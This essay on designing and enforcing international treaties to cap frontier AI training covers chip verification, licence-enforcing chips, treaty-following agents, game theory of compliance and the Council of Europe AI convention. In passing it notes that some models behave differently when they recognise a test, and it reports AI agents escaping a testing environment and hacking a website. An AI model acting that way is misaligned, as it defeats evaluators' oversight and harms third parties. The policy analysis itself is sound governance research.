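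Chips could also help to prove their location. A chip would exchange coded messages with servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the response time would cap the chip's possible distance from each server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is very cheap by the standards of arms control. The chips would first need better protection against tampering.

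Governments would rely partly on satellites to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips. At the rate assumed above, a site of that size would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about a month to reach 10^25. Satellites would therefore work much better for verifying Clause 1 as written than for verifying a stricter version.

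### Six layers of evidence

Knowing where the chips are doesn't establish what they were used for. Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods for checking chip use into six layers. Each layer could in principle establish all four facts by itself, and several together would provide backup.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A trustworthy record of what each chip ran | Early versions exist, with serious security problems still to solve |
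| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs research, sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
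| Interviews with employees | Inconsistencies in a declaration | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Evidence on any of the four facts | Already in use for other treaties, but hard for outsiders to check |

Power readings alone are weak evidence of AI training, because climate simulations also use a lot of electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that combines them with other signals, such as network use, has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operators cooperated.

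Sensors become more useful when a verifier can also repeat part of the declared work. Both sides would secure a small cluster of computers, where the verifier would rerun a sample of the company's jobs and check whether the results matched. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster, so the company's models and data would stay secret. Confidential computing, a security feature in some AI chips, is meant to do something similar inside the chip. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an American AI company.

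Several mediocre verification layers can add up to a good system. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it seven times out of eight. But real failures are often related. For example, all three layers might depend on the same incomplete chip registry.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states "could eventually" verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They expect the verification layers based on employees and intelligence gathering to provide some assurance with little preparation, but think a state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Their conclusion is therefore an informed judgement about technology that mostly doesn't exist yet.

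Intelligence from one government is especially hard to rely on in an agreement without a court, because the other parties have to judge it themselves and may be unable to check it. In February 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with what it said was evidence of banned Iraqi weapons. Other governments could not check the sources, and after the invasion American investigators found no stockpiles. If the United States accused China of a secret training run on similar evidence, China would deny it and the EU might reasonably hesitate. Inspectors who work for all the parties can at least give them the same facts to debate.

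### What the hardware can do now

Ansari examined 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are generally the least developed. Of the six mechanisms for verifying a party's claims, Ansari rates only physical inspection as fully ready. Nvidia designed the operation counters on its H100 chips for debugging, not for convincing a foreign government. The chips' confidential computing also did not yet cover jobs that use many chips at once, as frontier training does.

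Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. Governments can require such features mainly because so few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are one researcher's reading of published work and are only a rough guide.

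Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and checks its activity. They think engineers could probably design and test one in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. They agree that most of the methods need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government that let foreign inspectors stay permanently in its data centres could join an agreement before any of the new chips existed. Starting sooner would therefore mean accepting more intrusion, and Clause 2 of the example agreement matters more at the beginning than it would later.

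Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements to see which part of verification would fail first as the threshold fell. They expect monitoring of known sites and tracking of new chips to keep working, though at greater cost. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. The eight proposals focus less on this problem than on monitoring known sites. But if governments tracked every new chip from the day the agreement started, they would have to search only for those sold earlier, which is a strong argument for starting a registry well before the treaty. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time available to respond to a secret breakthrough shrinks as computing power grows, which is another reason not to delay.

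### Chips that enforce a licence

Some designs would stop a forbidden run instead of just detecting it. The chip would need a digital licence, which an authority would periodically renew by signing it with a secret key. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. In one scheme Ansari describes, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari thinks this still needs research, and that the protection should aim to let inspectors detect tampering, because no chip can be perfectly secure against the state that owns it.

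The International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a reactor. A treaty body that could switch off data centres would be much stronger, so the parties would care a great deal about who held the keys. Suppose each of the four parties to the example agreement held one, and every data centre's licence had to be renewed each month:

| Keys needed for renewal | What it would take to stop one party's chips |
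|---|---|
| One | Nothing could, since each party could renew its own licences |
| Two | All three other parties refuse to renew |
| Three | Any two other parties refuse |
| Four | Any one other party refuses |

If chips needed keys from two of the four governments to keep running, any three governments could stop them by withholding theirs. This matches the ozone treaty's "consensus minus one", except that the effect would be immediate. China would still object that the other three could combine against it. If chips needed three keys, China and the EU could stop American data centres, and the US Senate would be very unlikely to accept that. If they needed all four, any one government could extract concessions by threatening to shut down the others' hospitals and banks, which use the same chips. Ansari rates control by several governments as speculative, and no prototype exists.

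A chip can also apply only a rule that engineers have turned into numbers. It can count operations towards a threshold of 10^26, but someone still has to decide whether to treat several linked runs as one.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, could in principle apply a rule written in ordinary language. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states use agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. It mainly concerns agents that governments use, for example in intelligence, military or economic work.

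An official who receives an unlawful order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution. An AI agent designed only to serve its government would do none of these things, and might break a treaty without an order if that helped the government. Other states could not tell whether the government had intended the breach, so even an honest government would have trouble proving its good faith.

The article suggests that the agent reason through the treaty before it acts. If an official at a state laboratory told it to launch three linked training runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each without a licence, it might proceed like this:

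1. It compares the instruction with the treaty and finds that Clause 1 may apply.
2. It considers the possible readings. Each run is below the threshold, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26.
3. If the text does not settle the question, it looks up later agreements between the parties, or rulings by a body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates how likely the runs are to breach the treaty, and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows.
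5. If the risk is too high, it refuses, and may suggest applying for a licence instead.

Because AI agents can read very long documents, the parties could write far more detailed rules than usual, including rules for situations that haven't arisen yet, though they would still have to agree on them. The text would not need to be legally binding, since governments could configure their agents to treat a political declaration as if it were law.

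### Who would settle the treaty's meaning

By default, the agents would use the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which do not require an interpreter to be human. But a vague clause can have several defensible readings, and government lawyers tend to choose the one that suits their government. The article concedes that states would probably want their agents to do the same to some degree. American agents might then count linked runs separately while Chinese agents added them together, and each government could say that its agents were following the treaty.

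The article's alternative is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral body whose rulings the agents would consult. This would probably work better, but a permanent body with compulsory jurisdiction and binding rulings would be the kind of court the agreement was meant to do without. It might be more powerful than the European Court of Justice in one respect, because agents could apply a new ruling as soon as it reached their database, while the European Court needs national judges to apply its answers.

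Several objections concern whether the agents would be good enough lawyers. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international contest for law students. Scores ranged from average to nearly perfect, though judges found the legal analysis weaker than the arguments' organisation. In another experiment, AI models correctly explained how to identify customary law, then relied on a general search of the literature instead of evidence of what states do. The article acknowledges that current agents are too unreliable for the scheme. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements, but that doing the same with more capable ones may be extremely difficult.

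A related objection is that the reasons an AI model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The article replies that governments could test the agents until they accepted the results, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of the rulings. This is a fair answer for routine questions but a weaker one for the most important questions because, as the article acknowledges, some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

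The legal objections seem easier to meet. The article suggests that even in dualist states such as Britain, agents could often follow the treaty text instead of a national statute. They could treat the text as a technical standard because the treaty's legal duties would still fall only on the state. The article also rejects legal personhood for agents, since a government could then blame the agent for a breach. It argues that the state should be held responsible because the state instructs the agent and can switch it off. The International Law Commission has written that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being", but the article argues that deploying the agent may be enough. The parties could remove the doubt by saying so in the treaty.

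In practice, the other parties would also have to know which agents a government was actually using and what instructions it had given them. Treaty-following agents might reduce the need for inspectors, but governments would need some of the same verification methods before they could trust the agents. An agent can also refuse only its own part of the work, so it can't stop engineers from starting the run themselves.

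### Compared with direct effect

Direct effect usually matters only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. A chip that needs a licence to operate would enforce a limit before a breach, in any country. If the parties required this licensing to be built into all advanced chips, the limit would apply to a laboratory even in a country that had not signed the treaty and whose courts did not apply it. A later statute permitting the training run would not restart the chips unless the government also obtained the licensing keys.

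Treaty-following agents would have a more limited reach, because each government could configure its own agents but would have to pass a law requiring private developers to build agents that follow the treaty. The article also suggests making states responsible for every agent that operates from their territory, which would give them a reason to pass such laws. A government could still repeal the law or replace the agents.

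The largest difference is that *Van Gend en Loos* gave an importer a right against its own government, while a chip that stops working gives a company no rights, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The meter might be faulty, or the licensing office might have lost the company's application. The company would want its computers running again within hours and compensation for the interruption, and someone would have to hear its case. European judges would probably insist on a hearing, as they did when the EU froze Yassin Kadi's assets. The parties could let each country's courts hear such appeals, but then a national judge could order the licensing authority to turn the chips back on, and the other three governments would have to decide whether to obey the order.

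## Why states keep or leave agreements that no one can enforce

Nobody could force the other three governments to obey that judge's order. Each of the other routes also reaches a point where a powerful government has to accept a result it dislikes, and no one can compel it to. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. National constitutions have no stronger foundation than a self-enforcing treaty would have.

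### Constitutions have no outside enforcer either

International law has no police force above the states, and the law professors Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) point out in *Law for States* that constitutional law has the same gap. The state can arrest a burglar, but no higher power can arrest a government that breaks the constitution. Courts don't close the gap, because they are part of the government and control neither its money nor its soldiers. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He hoped to give officials selfish reasons to defend the rules, for example by making Congress and the president rivals.

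Britain follows many constitutional rules, called conventions, that no court enforces. For example, a bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, and by convention the monarch always gives it. The last refusal was in 1708. If a king refused today, judges would have to treat the bill as having no legal force, but he would probably lose what remains of his political role. The House of Lords broke a convention in 1909, when it rejected the government's budget. After two general elections, Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such bills.

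Conventions are weaker when few people will defend them. By convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not enforce the convention, even though it was written into a statute. The UK Parliament then passed major Brexit laws in 2018 and 2020 over Scottish objections, and most voters in England hardly reacted.

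Swiss judges, like Dutch ones, must apply national statutes even if they consider them unconstitutional. Judges in both countries can often rely on the European Convention on Human Rights instead, so neither country entirely lacks judicial review of statutes. Still, both parliaments mostly respect their constitutions without a court forcing them to. Swiss legislators also know that 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on any new federal law. But in 1984 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court found that taxing married couples more heavily than unmarried ones violated the constitution. The cantons had to change their taxes, but the court could not touch the federal income tax, which went on penalising many married couples for decades.

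Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, argues that relying on courts to enforce a constitution "merely pushes the question back" to why powerful people listen to judges. Likewise, adding a court to an AI agreement would not explain why Washington or Beijing would obey the court. But a court could still be useful, because its findings help everyone else react together. Without one, the parties would need another way to coordinate their response.

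Levinson (2024) later extended the argument to book length in *Law for Leviathan*. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book, objects that Levinson still judges law by how well it controls behaviour, and so confuses authority with coercion. A review of the earlier article on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, adds that game theory may explain why states comply but cannot settle whether a rule is law. Both objections are fair, but they concern whether a rule is binding, not whether the United States and China would obey it.

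Goldsmith and Levinson find much the same explanations for obedience to international law and to constitutional law. Some rules are easy to keep. Many members of the treaty banning landmines, for example, had no use for mines anyway. In other cases each side gives up a short-term gain because the other does too, as when a governing party tolerates its critics and expects the same tolerance after it loses power. Sometimes any settled rule is better than a continuing quarrel. Officials may also come to believe in the rule.

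### Agreeing in advance what to resist

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) explains how a constitution can restrain a ruler whom no group can restrain alone. He treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens.

Suppose a ruler governs two groups, A and B, and can be stopped only if both resist. In an example with invented numbers, the ruler tries to seize property worth 3 from A, and each group that resists loses 1. If both resist, A loses 1 but keeps the 3. B loses 1 and gains nothing immediately, so it is tempted to stay out, and the ruler can offer it a share of the property to make sure it does. B has a reason to help only if it expects A to help in return when the ruler turns on B.

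The two groups also have to agree on what counts as an attack. A might call a new tax theft while B considers it normal. A constitution helps by listing in advance the acts that both groups will resist. If the ruler expects them to resist together, there is no point in attempting those acts, and the limit holds without an enforcer.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s the Crown took control of town charters to keep the Whig party out of Parliament, and the rival Tories mostly accepted this. When James II then turned on the Tories as well, leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things no monarch could do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament.

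Self-enforcing constitutions are hard to build. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted since 1789 have had a half-life of only sixteen years. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, think the US constitution had become self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which led to civil war. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution must help citizens resist violations together and must also lower the stakes of politics so that losing is bearable. The second condition is harder to meet for frontier AI, because each power may fear that it could never recover from losing.

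### Can states play the part of citizens?

One objection is that a treaty has no electorate to vote a violator out of office, and no shared civil service whose officials could refuse an unlawful order. The first US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was similar to a treaty in that it was essentially a compact among thirteen states. According to Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, the Articles made it virtually impossible to enforce national measures, and the states had incentives to shirk their obligations. Although the states shared a language and had just won a war together, they left the national government short of money.

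The Articles of Confederation also show that entrenchment can fail. They called the union perpetual and required every state's consent to any change, but the 1787 Constitution that replaced them took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

One answer to the objection is that the other states can do what citizens do in Weingast's model. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, study how ordinary people can sustain law by refusing to cooperate with violators or by damaging their reputations. Those people need a reason to take part and a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and an institution can supply the standard if its rules are clear, stable and open. Although the model is about individuals, it suggests that an AI agreement could work with much less than a court. A panel with no power to summon anyone could publicly classify a training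 run as licensed or unlicensed, and each party would decide what penalty to impose.

Domestic officials, companies and legislators may also come to value the agreement, as the Andean patent agencies valued theirs. In the United States, the EU and Britain, they could make a breach politically damaging. China permits no organised opposition, so outsiders would have less reason to count on such groups to deter a breach there.

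Goldsmith and Levinson concede that self-enforcement may be harder among states, because their interests and values differ more than those of groups within a country. Having only four parties helps. But an American government that wanted to break the agreement could offer Britain early access to the new model, much as the ruler buys off group B. If China broke it, the other three would find it easier to unite. Neither the EU nor Britain could stop a great power that was willing to accept the consequences, so the agreement would depend mainly on whether the United States and China each expected to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

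### A repeated game between two AI powers

Game theory can make that condition more exact. Suppose two powers decide in each period, say a year, whether to restrain their AI training or race ahead. The payoffs are invented units of how well each government thinks it is doing:

| | Other power restrains | Other power races |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 5 | 1 |

If they played this prisoner's dilemma only once, each would race, because racing gives each a better result whatever the other does. Both would then get 1 when they could have had 3.

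Repetition can change the result. Suppose both powers start with restraint, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other cheating. In any period when one power cheats, the other detects it with probability *p*. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a government cares about the future, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.8, a payoff next year counts 80% as much as the same payoff today.

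Permanent restraint is worth:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Let *V* be the value of cheating until caught. The violator gets 5 now. With probability *p*, the other power then catches it and both race for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) from the next period on. Otherwise the violator is back where it started, with an expected value of *V*. So:

V = 5 + δ[p/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)V]

Restraint holds if 3/(1 − δ) is at least as large as *V*. Solving for *V* and simplifying gives:

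3(1 − δ + δp) ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δp

2δp ≥ 2(1 − δ)

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p)

If detection is certain, δ must be at least 0.5. If the chance of detection, *p*, is one half, δ must be at least 0.67, and if it is one quarter, at least 0.8. Better inspections therefore let less patient governments keep the agreement. Expecting the agreement to collapse anyway has the same effect as impatience. A perfectly patient government that sees a 25% chance of collapse every year effectively has a δ of 0.75. It would keep the agreement if *p* were one half, but not if *p* were one quarter.

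The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when *p* is close to zero. The convention has no inspectors. Parties can leave on three months' notice, but none has. The Soviet Union faced so little risk of detection that it had no need to leave. It stayed in and secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Racing for ever also hurts the side that imposes it, so after a breach both powers would be tempted to forgive and return to a payoff of 3, which weakens the threat. An inspector's mistake could also start a permanent race. A shorter penalty can work if detection is good. When detection is certain (*p* = 1), two periods of racing are enough to deter cheating if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. One period is never enough, because the violator gains 2 now and loses only a discounted 2 later.

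### When a breach gives a lasting lead

So far the model assumes that a violator loses its advantage once the other side catches it. Suppose it keeps *w* per period after detection, where the basic game gave it 1. The condition becomes:

2(1 − δ) ≤ δp(3 − w)

The left side is the temptation to cheat and the right side is the expected loss from getting caught. The table shows the lowest δ at which restraint still holds:

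| Violator's payoff after detection (*w*) | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 3 or more | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When *w* is 3 or more, a violator is at least as well off after detection as it would have been under the agreement. The right side of the condition is then zero or negative, while the left side is positive for every δ below 1, so the agreement cannot hold even with perfect inspections and very patient governments.

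The size of *w* for frontier AI is uncertain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes, based on recent evidence, that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. A lead that short suggests a low *w*, because the other side soon catches up. But if a forbidden model could greatly speed up the development of its successors, the lead might grow, and deleting the model after an inspection would not erase what its developers had learned. The parties would then have to stop the training run before it finished.

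Sanctions lower *w*, but the parties could also make racing less tempting. If they shared the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI, racing alone might be worth 4 instead of 5. With a *p* of one quarter and no lasting lead, that change would lower the required δ from 0.8 to 0.67.

The model leaves out a good deal, including differences between the two powers and disagreements inside each government. Its largest simplification is that both powers know the payoffs. A government that thinks a dangerous AI system would escape its own control as well as everyone else's may value racing alone below 3, and so hold back without any threat. One that thinks the danger is exaggerated may value mutual racing above 3 and have no reason to sign. Finke makes the demanding assumption that the parties fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war.

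### The law on leaving

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave under the treaty's terms or with every party's consent. Under Article 55, a treaty with several parties does not end merely because departures leave fewer members than it needed to enter into force. In the example agreement, Britain's exit would therefore not automatically free the other three parties, even if the agreement had needed all four to enter into force.

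The example agreement doesn't mention withdrawal, so whether a state could lawfully leave would depend largely on Article 56's exception for treaties whose nature implies a right to withdraw. Lawyers often cite alliances as treaties that imply this right and border settlements as treaties that don't. An AI agreement could be argued either way, and without a court to decide, each government would accept the argument it preferred.

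Article 62 offers another way out if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. The argument is weak because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone drafting an AI treaty would foresee this one. The International Court of Justice also interpreted the rule narrowly in 1997, when it refused to let Hungary cite the end of communism as grounds for abandoning a dam project with Slovakia.

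The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, partly for the sake of appearances. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, governments recorded their view that the organisation would not force a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to leave. But they did not want to repeat the experience of the League of Nations, whose covenant allowed withdrawal on two years' notice. Japan and Germany both gave notice in 1933. UN membership has been much more durable, though probably more because a seat is useful than because the Charter lacks an exit clause.

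### Who left, and what it cost

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. North Korea suspended its notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and that only one day of the old notice remained. Many other parties have never accepted this, but they have never formally settled North Korea's status. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

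The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty without such a dispute. The treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Russia called this a mistake, but signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with the United States the following May.

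The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the missiles described earlier, broke down over an alleged violation. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and no neutral body had the power to settle the dispute. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. An AI agreement could also fail because of a disputed breach or a rival that never joined.

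The most recent exits were from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours decided they might need mines to defend themselves. All five gave the required six months' notice, and the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. They had kept the ban for years, but their compliance had depended partly on feeling safe.

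The landmine convention also requires a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice period ends to remain a party until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Other parties disputed that the text allowed this. The clause prevented a lawful withdrawal during the war, as intended, but it did not keep mines from being used.

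No court decided whether the reasons for leaving were good enough in any of these cases. The clauses mainly produced a delay and a public explanation, which were minor burdens for a powerful state. Most of these governments left because they came to see the threat differently.

### Finke's proposal

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation used to train AI models, while some other states still have modest AI capabilities. It also assumes that no one can switch off another party's chips. Under these assumptions, reputation is the main reason to comply.

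Finke's survey covers earlier agreements on weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They deal mostly with states that want to leave early. An AI cap needs both kinds of rule, because it would also hold back useful technology and most governments would not want it to last forever. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition".

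A good condition should track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments enough freedom and preferably have worked before. Finke ranks them in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. No candidate does well on all four:

- A fixed end date is easy to check and familiar, but it ignores whether AI has become safe. Developers could also spend the last months preparing to race.
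- Withdrawal after extraordinary events protects sovereignty, but says little about the danger and invites disputes.
- A record without AI accidents is easy to observe, but may not show that stronger systems would be safe, and someone could stage an accident to keep the cap in place.
- Progress in safety research and in society's defences would track the danger best, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure it.

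Finke therefore recommends postponing the hardest question, which is how to set the conditions for relaxing the cap. The cap would apply from the first day and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose these conditions. They would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. If extraordinary events occurred, any party could leave on four months' notice.

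The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a rival data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build. If an outsider began such a project, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

The proposal sensibly allows for how little anyone knows today, but its five-year term is a weakness. If both powers in the repeated game knew that the agreement would end after year five, neither would fear a penalty for racing in that year, so both would race. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in year four, and by the same reasoning cooperation would fail from the start. In laboratory versions of the game, people usually cooperate until near the end, so this reasoning is too strict, but the last year or two would still be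 dangerous. The prospect of an extension helps only if the parties think it likely, and a government that wanted to resume training could refuse to extend. Keeping the cap until the parties agreed to relax it would instead let the most cautious government block any change, and fewer governments would sign.

### Strict exit terms or more members

Laurence Helfer argued in "Exiting Treaties" (2005) that a right to leave works like insurance. A government takes less risk by joining sooner or promising more if it can leave when things go badly. This matters especially for AI because a government's view of the risks may change within months. If the agreement had no exit, the US Senate would very likely refuse it, because it would bind the country permanently to a limit on a technology nobody understands well.

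But an easy exit weakens every other party's confidence. Finke notes, however, that governments become more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and the game's payoffs support this. A power that leaves openly gives its rival time to respond. Both then race and get 1, so leaving is worse than staying as long as restraint is still worth 3. A power that cheats secretly gets 5 until the other side catches it. Open withdrawal is therefore the less dangerous way for an agreement to fail, and the agreement's terms should make it more attractive than cheating.

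The best compromise is probably to allow withdrawal but make it slow, public and closely watched. Inspections and the licence requirement should continue until the notice period ends. Otherwise a government could begin a forbidden training run on the day it gave notice. At the chip speed assumed earlier for inspections, a site with 100,000 leading chips would need only about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP.

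Four months' notice is short for powers that already have such sites. The twelve months under Article 56 would leave more time to negotiate, but a government that saw an outsider catching up would be tempted to cheat before its notice ran out. The parties could normally require twelve months' notice and shorten it to four if the technical panel confirmed that an outsider was close to crossing the threshold.

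National law can also make leaving harder. American presidents have often left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty. Members of Congress sued him, and a federal judge dismissed the case. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, although no court has tested whether such a law is constitutional. In China the decision to end a treaty belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which the Communist Party controls, so a similar law there would reassure other signatories much less.

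## Existing and proposed agreements on frontier AI

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it covers hardly any frontier training and is not in force. In 2026 they added several political statements, some of which conflict with each other. No government has yet agreed to a compute threshold that can be lowered by vote, or to a licence requirement for chips. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stronger agreements, most of which rely on governments rather than judges for enforcement.

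### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries took part in the drafting, according to the Council of Europe, but China did not.

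The convention mainly protects people from harmful uses of AI. For example, if a city's AI system denies a tenant housing benefit, the tenant should be able to complain to an authority, find out whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, and learn enough about the system to contest the decision. Governments must also keep assessing the risks of such systems, and they can ban particular uses.

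These duties hardly apply to frontier training. Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence entirely. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law. A third exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless a test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a model with three times the computation the example agreement permits would be doing this kind of research.

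The exception for tests may prove useful. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A government could reasonably decide that the convention covers tests in which AI agents might break into other people's computers. But the convention would still not limit how large a model anyone may train.

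The drafters also softened the rules for companies. The first drafts applied to both public and private bodies and gave people specific rights, such as having a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped both. The final text applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice and can change it at any time.

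Norway chose the first option, Ukraine chose the second, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its own AI Act. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. This seems right for frontier AI, because private companies train most of the leading models.

### What the convention has instead of a court

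Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. They can ask the Conference of the Parties for help, but it can only recommend an interpretation, not impose one. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining. Each must also give an independent national body the power to oversee compliance, and that body is the closest equivalent to a judge if the government breaks the convention.

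The convention scores low on most of the five properties. Nearly every duty requires "each Party" to adopt measures. Dutch judges directly applied a clause of this type in the tobacco treaty, but banning smoke from indoor public places is a much clearer task than ensuring "adequate transparency". EU judges also have little room to apply the convention directly, because the proposed decision to join, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), provides for the EU to implement it exclusively through EU legislation. A judge in Berlin would therefore normally apply the AI Act rather than the convention.

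An amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government can block it. Any party can leave at any time by giving notice. A country that did not help draft the convention can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. China would therefore need the consent of all of them to join.

The AI convention gives no role to the Council of Europe's supranational court, the European Court of Human Rights, but the court could still use the convention indirectly. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the judges relied on international labour rules, including some that Turkey had not accepted, to find a right to collective bargaining in the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone harmed by a government's use of an AI system could bring a case under the human rights convention, and the judges could interpret it in light of the AI convention.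 This is perhaps the AI convention's best chance of gaining constitution-like force, but it depends on a supranational court whose rulings do not bind the United States or China.

Under Article 27 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, EU members apply EU rules among themselves on the subjects the convention covers. The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries and prevails over their national laws, and the European Court of Justice is its final interpreter. It comes closer to a constitution than any other international rules on frontier AI, and it belongs to a legal system that already had a supranational court.

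### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence can take effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it and at least three more months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). That ratification came from the EU in May (Council of Europe, 2026), and it does not count towards the required three because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. Even if four member states had ratified that day in October, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

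Some websites claim that the Council of Europe's AI convention took effect long ago. According to an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), the convention would enter into force that November, after Britain, France, Norway and others had ratified it. The Dutch database lists Britain and Norway only as signatories and does not list France.

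The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Portfolio explains that he means it is hard law in form, because it is a treaty, but has so far mostly served to send a signal. Governments that sign can say they support the first binding AI treaty before they have to change anything at home.

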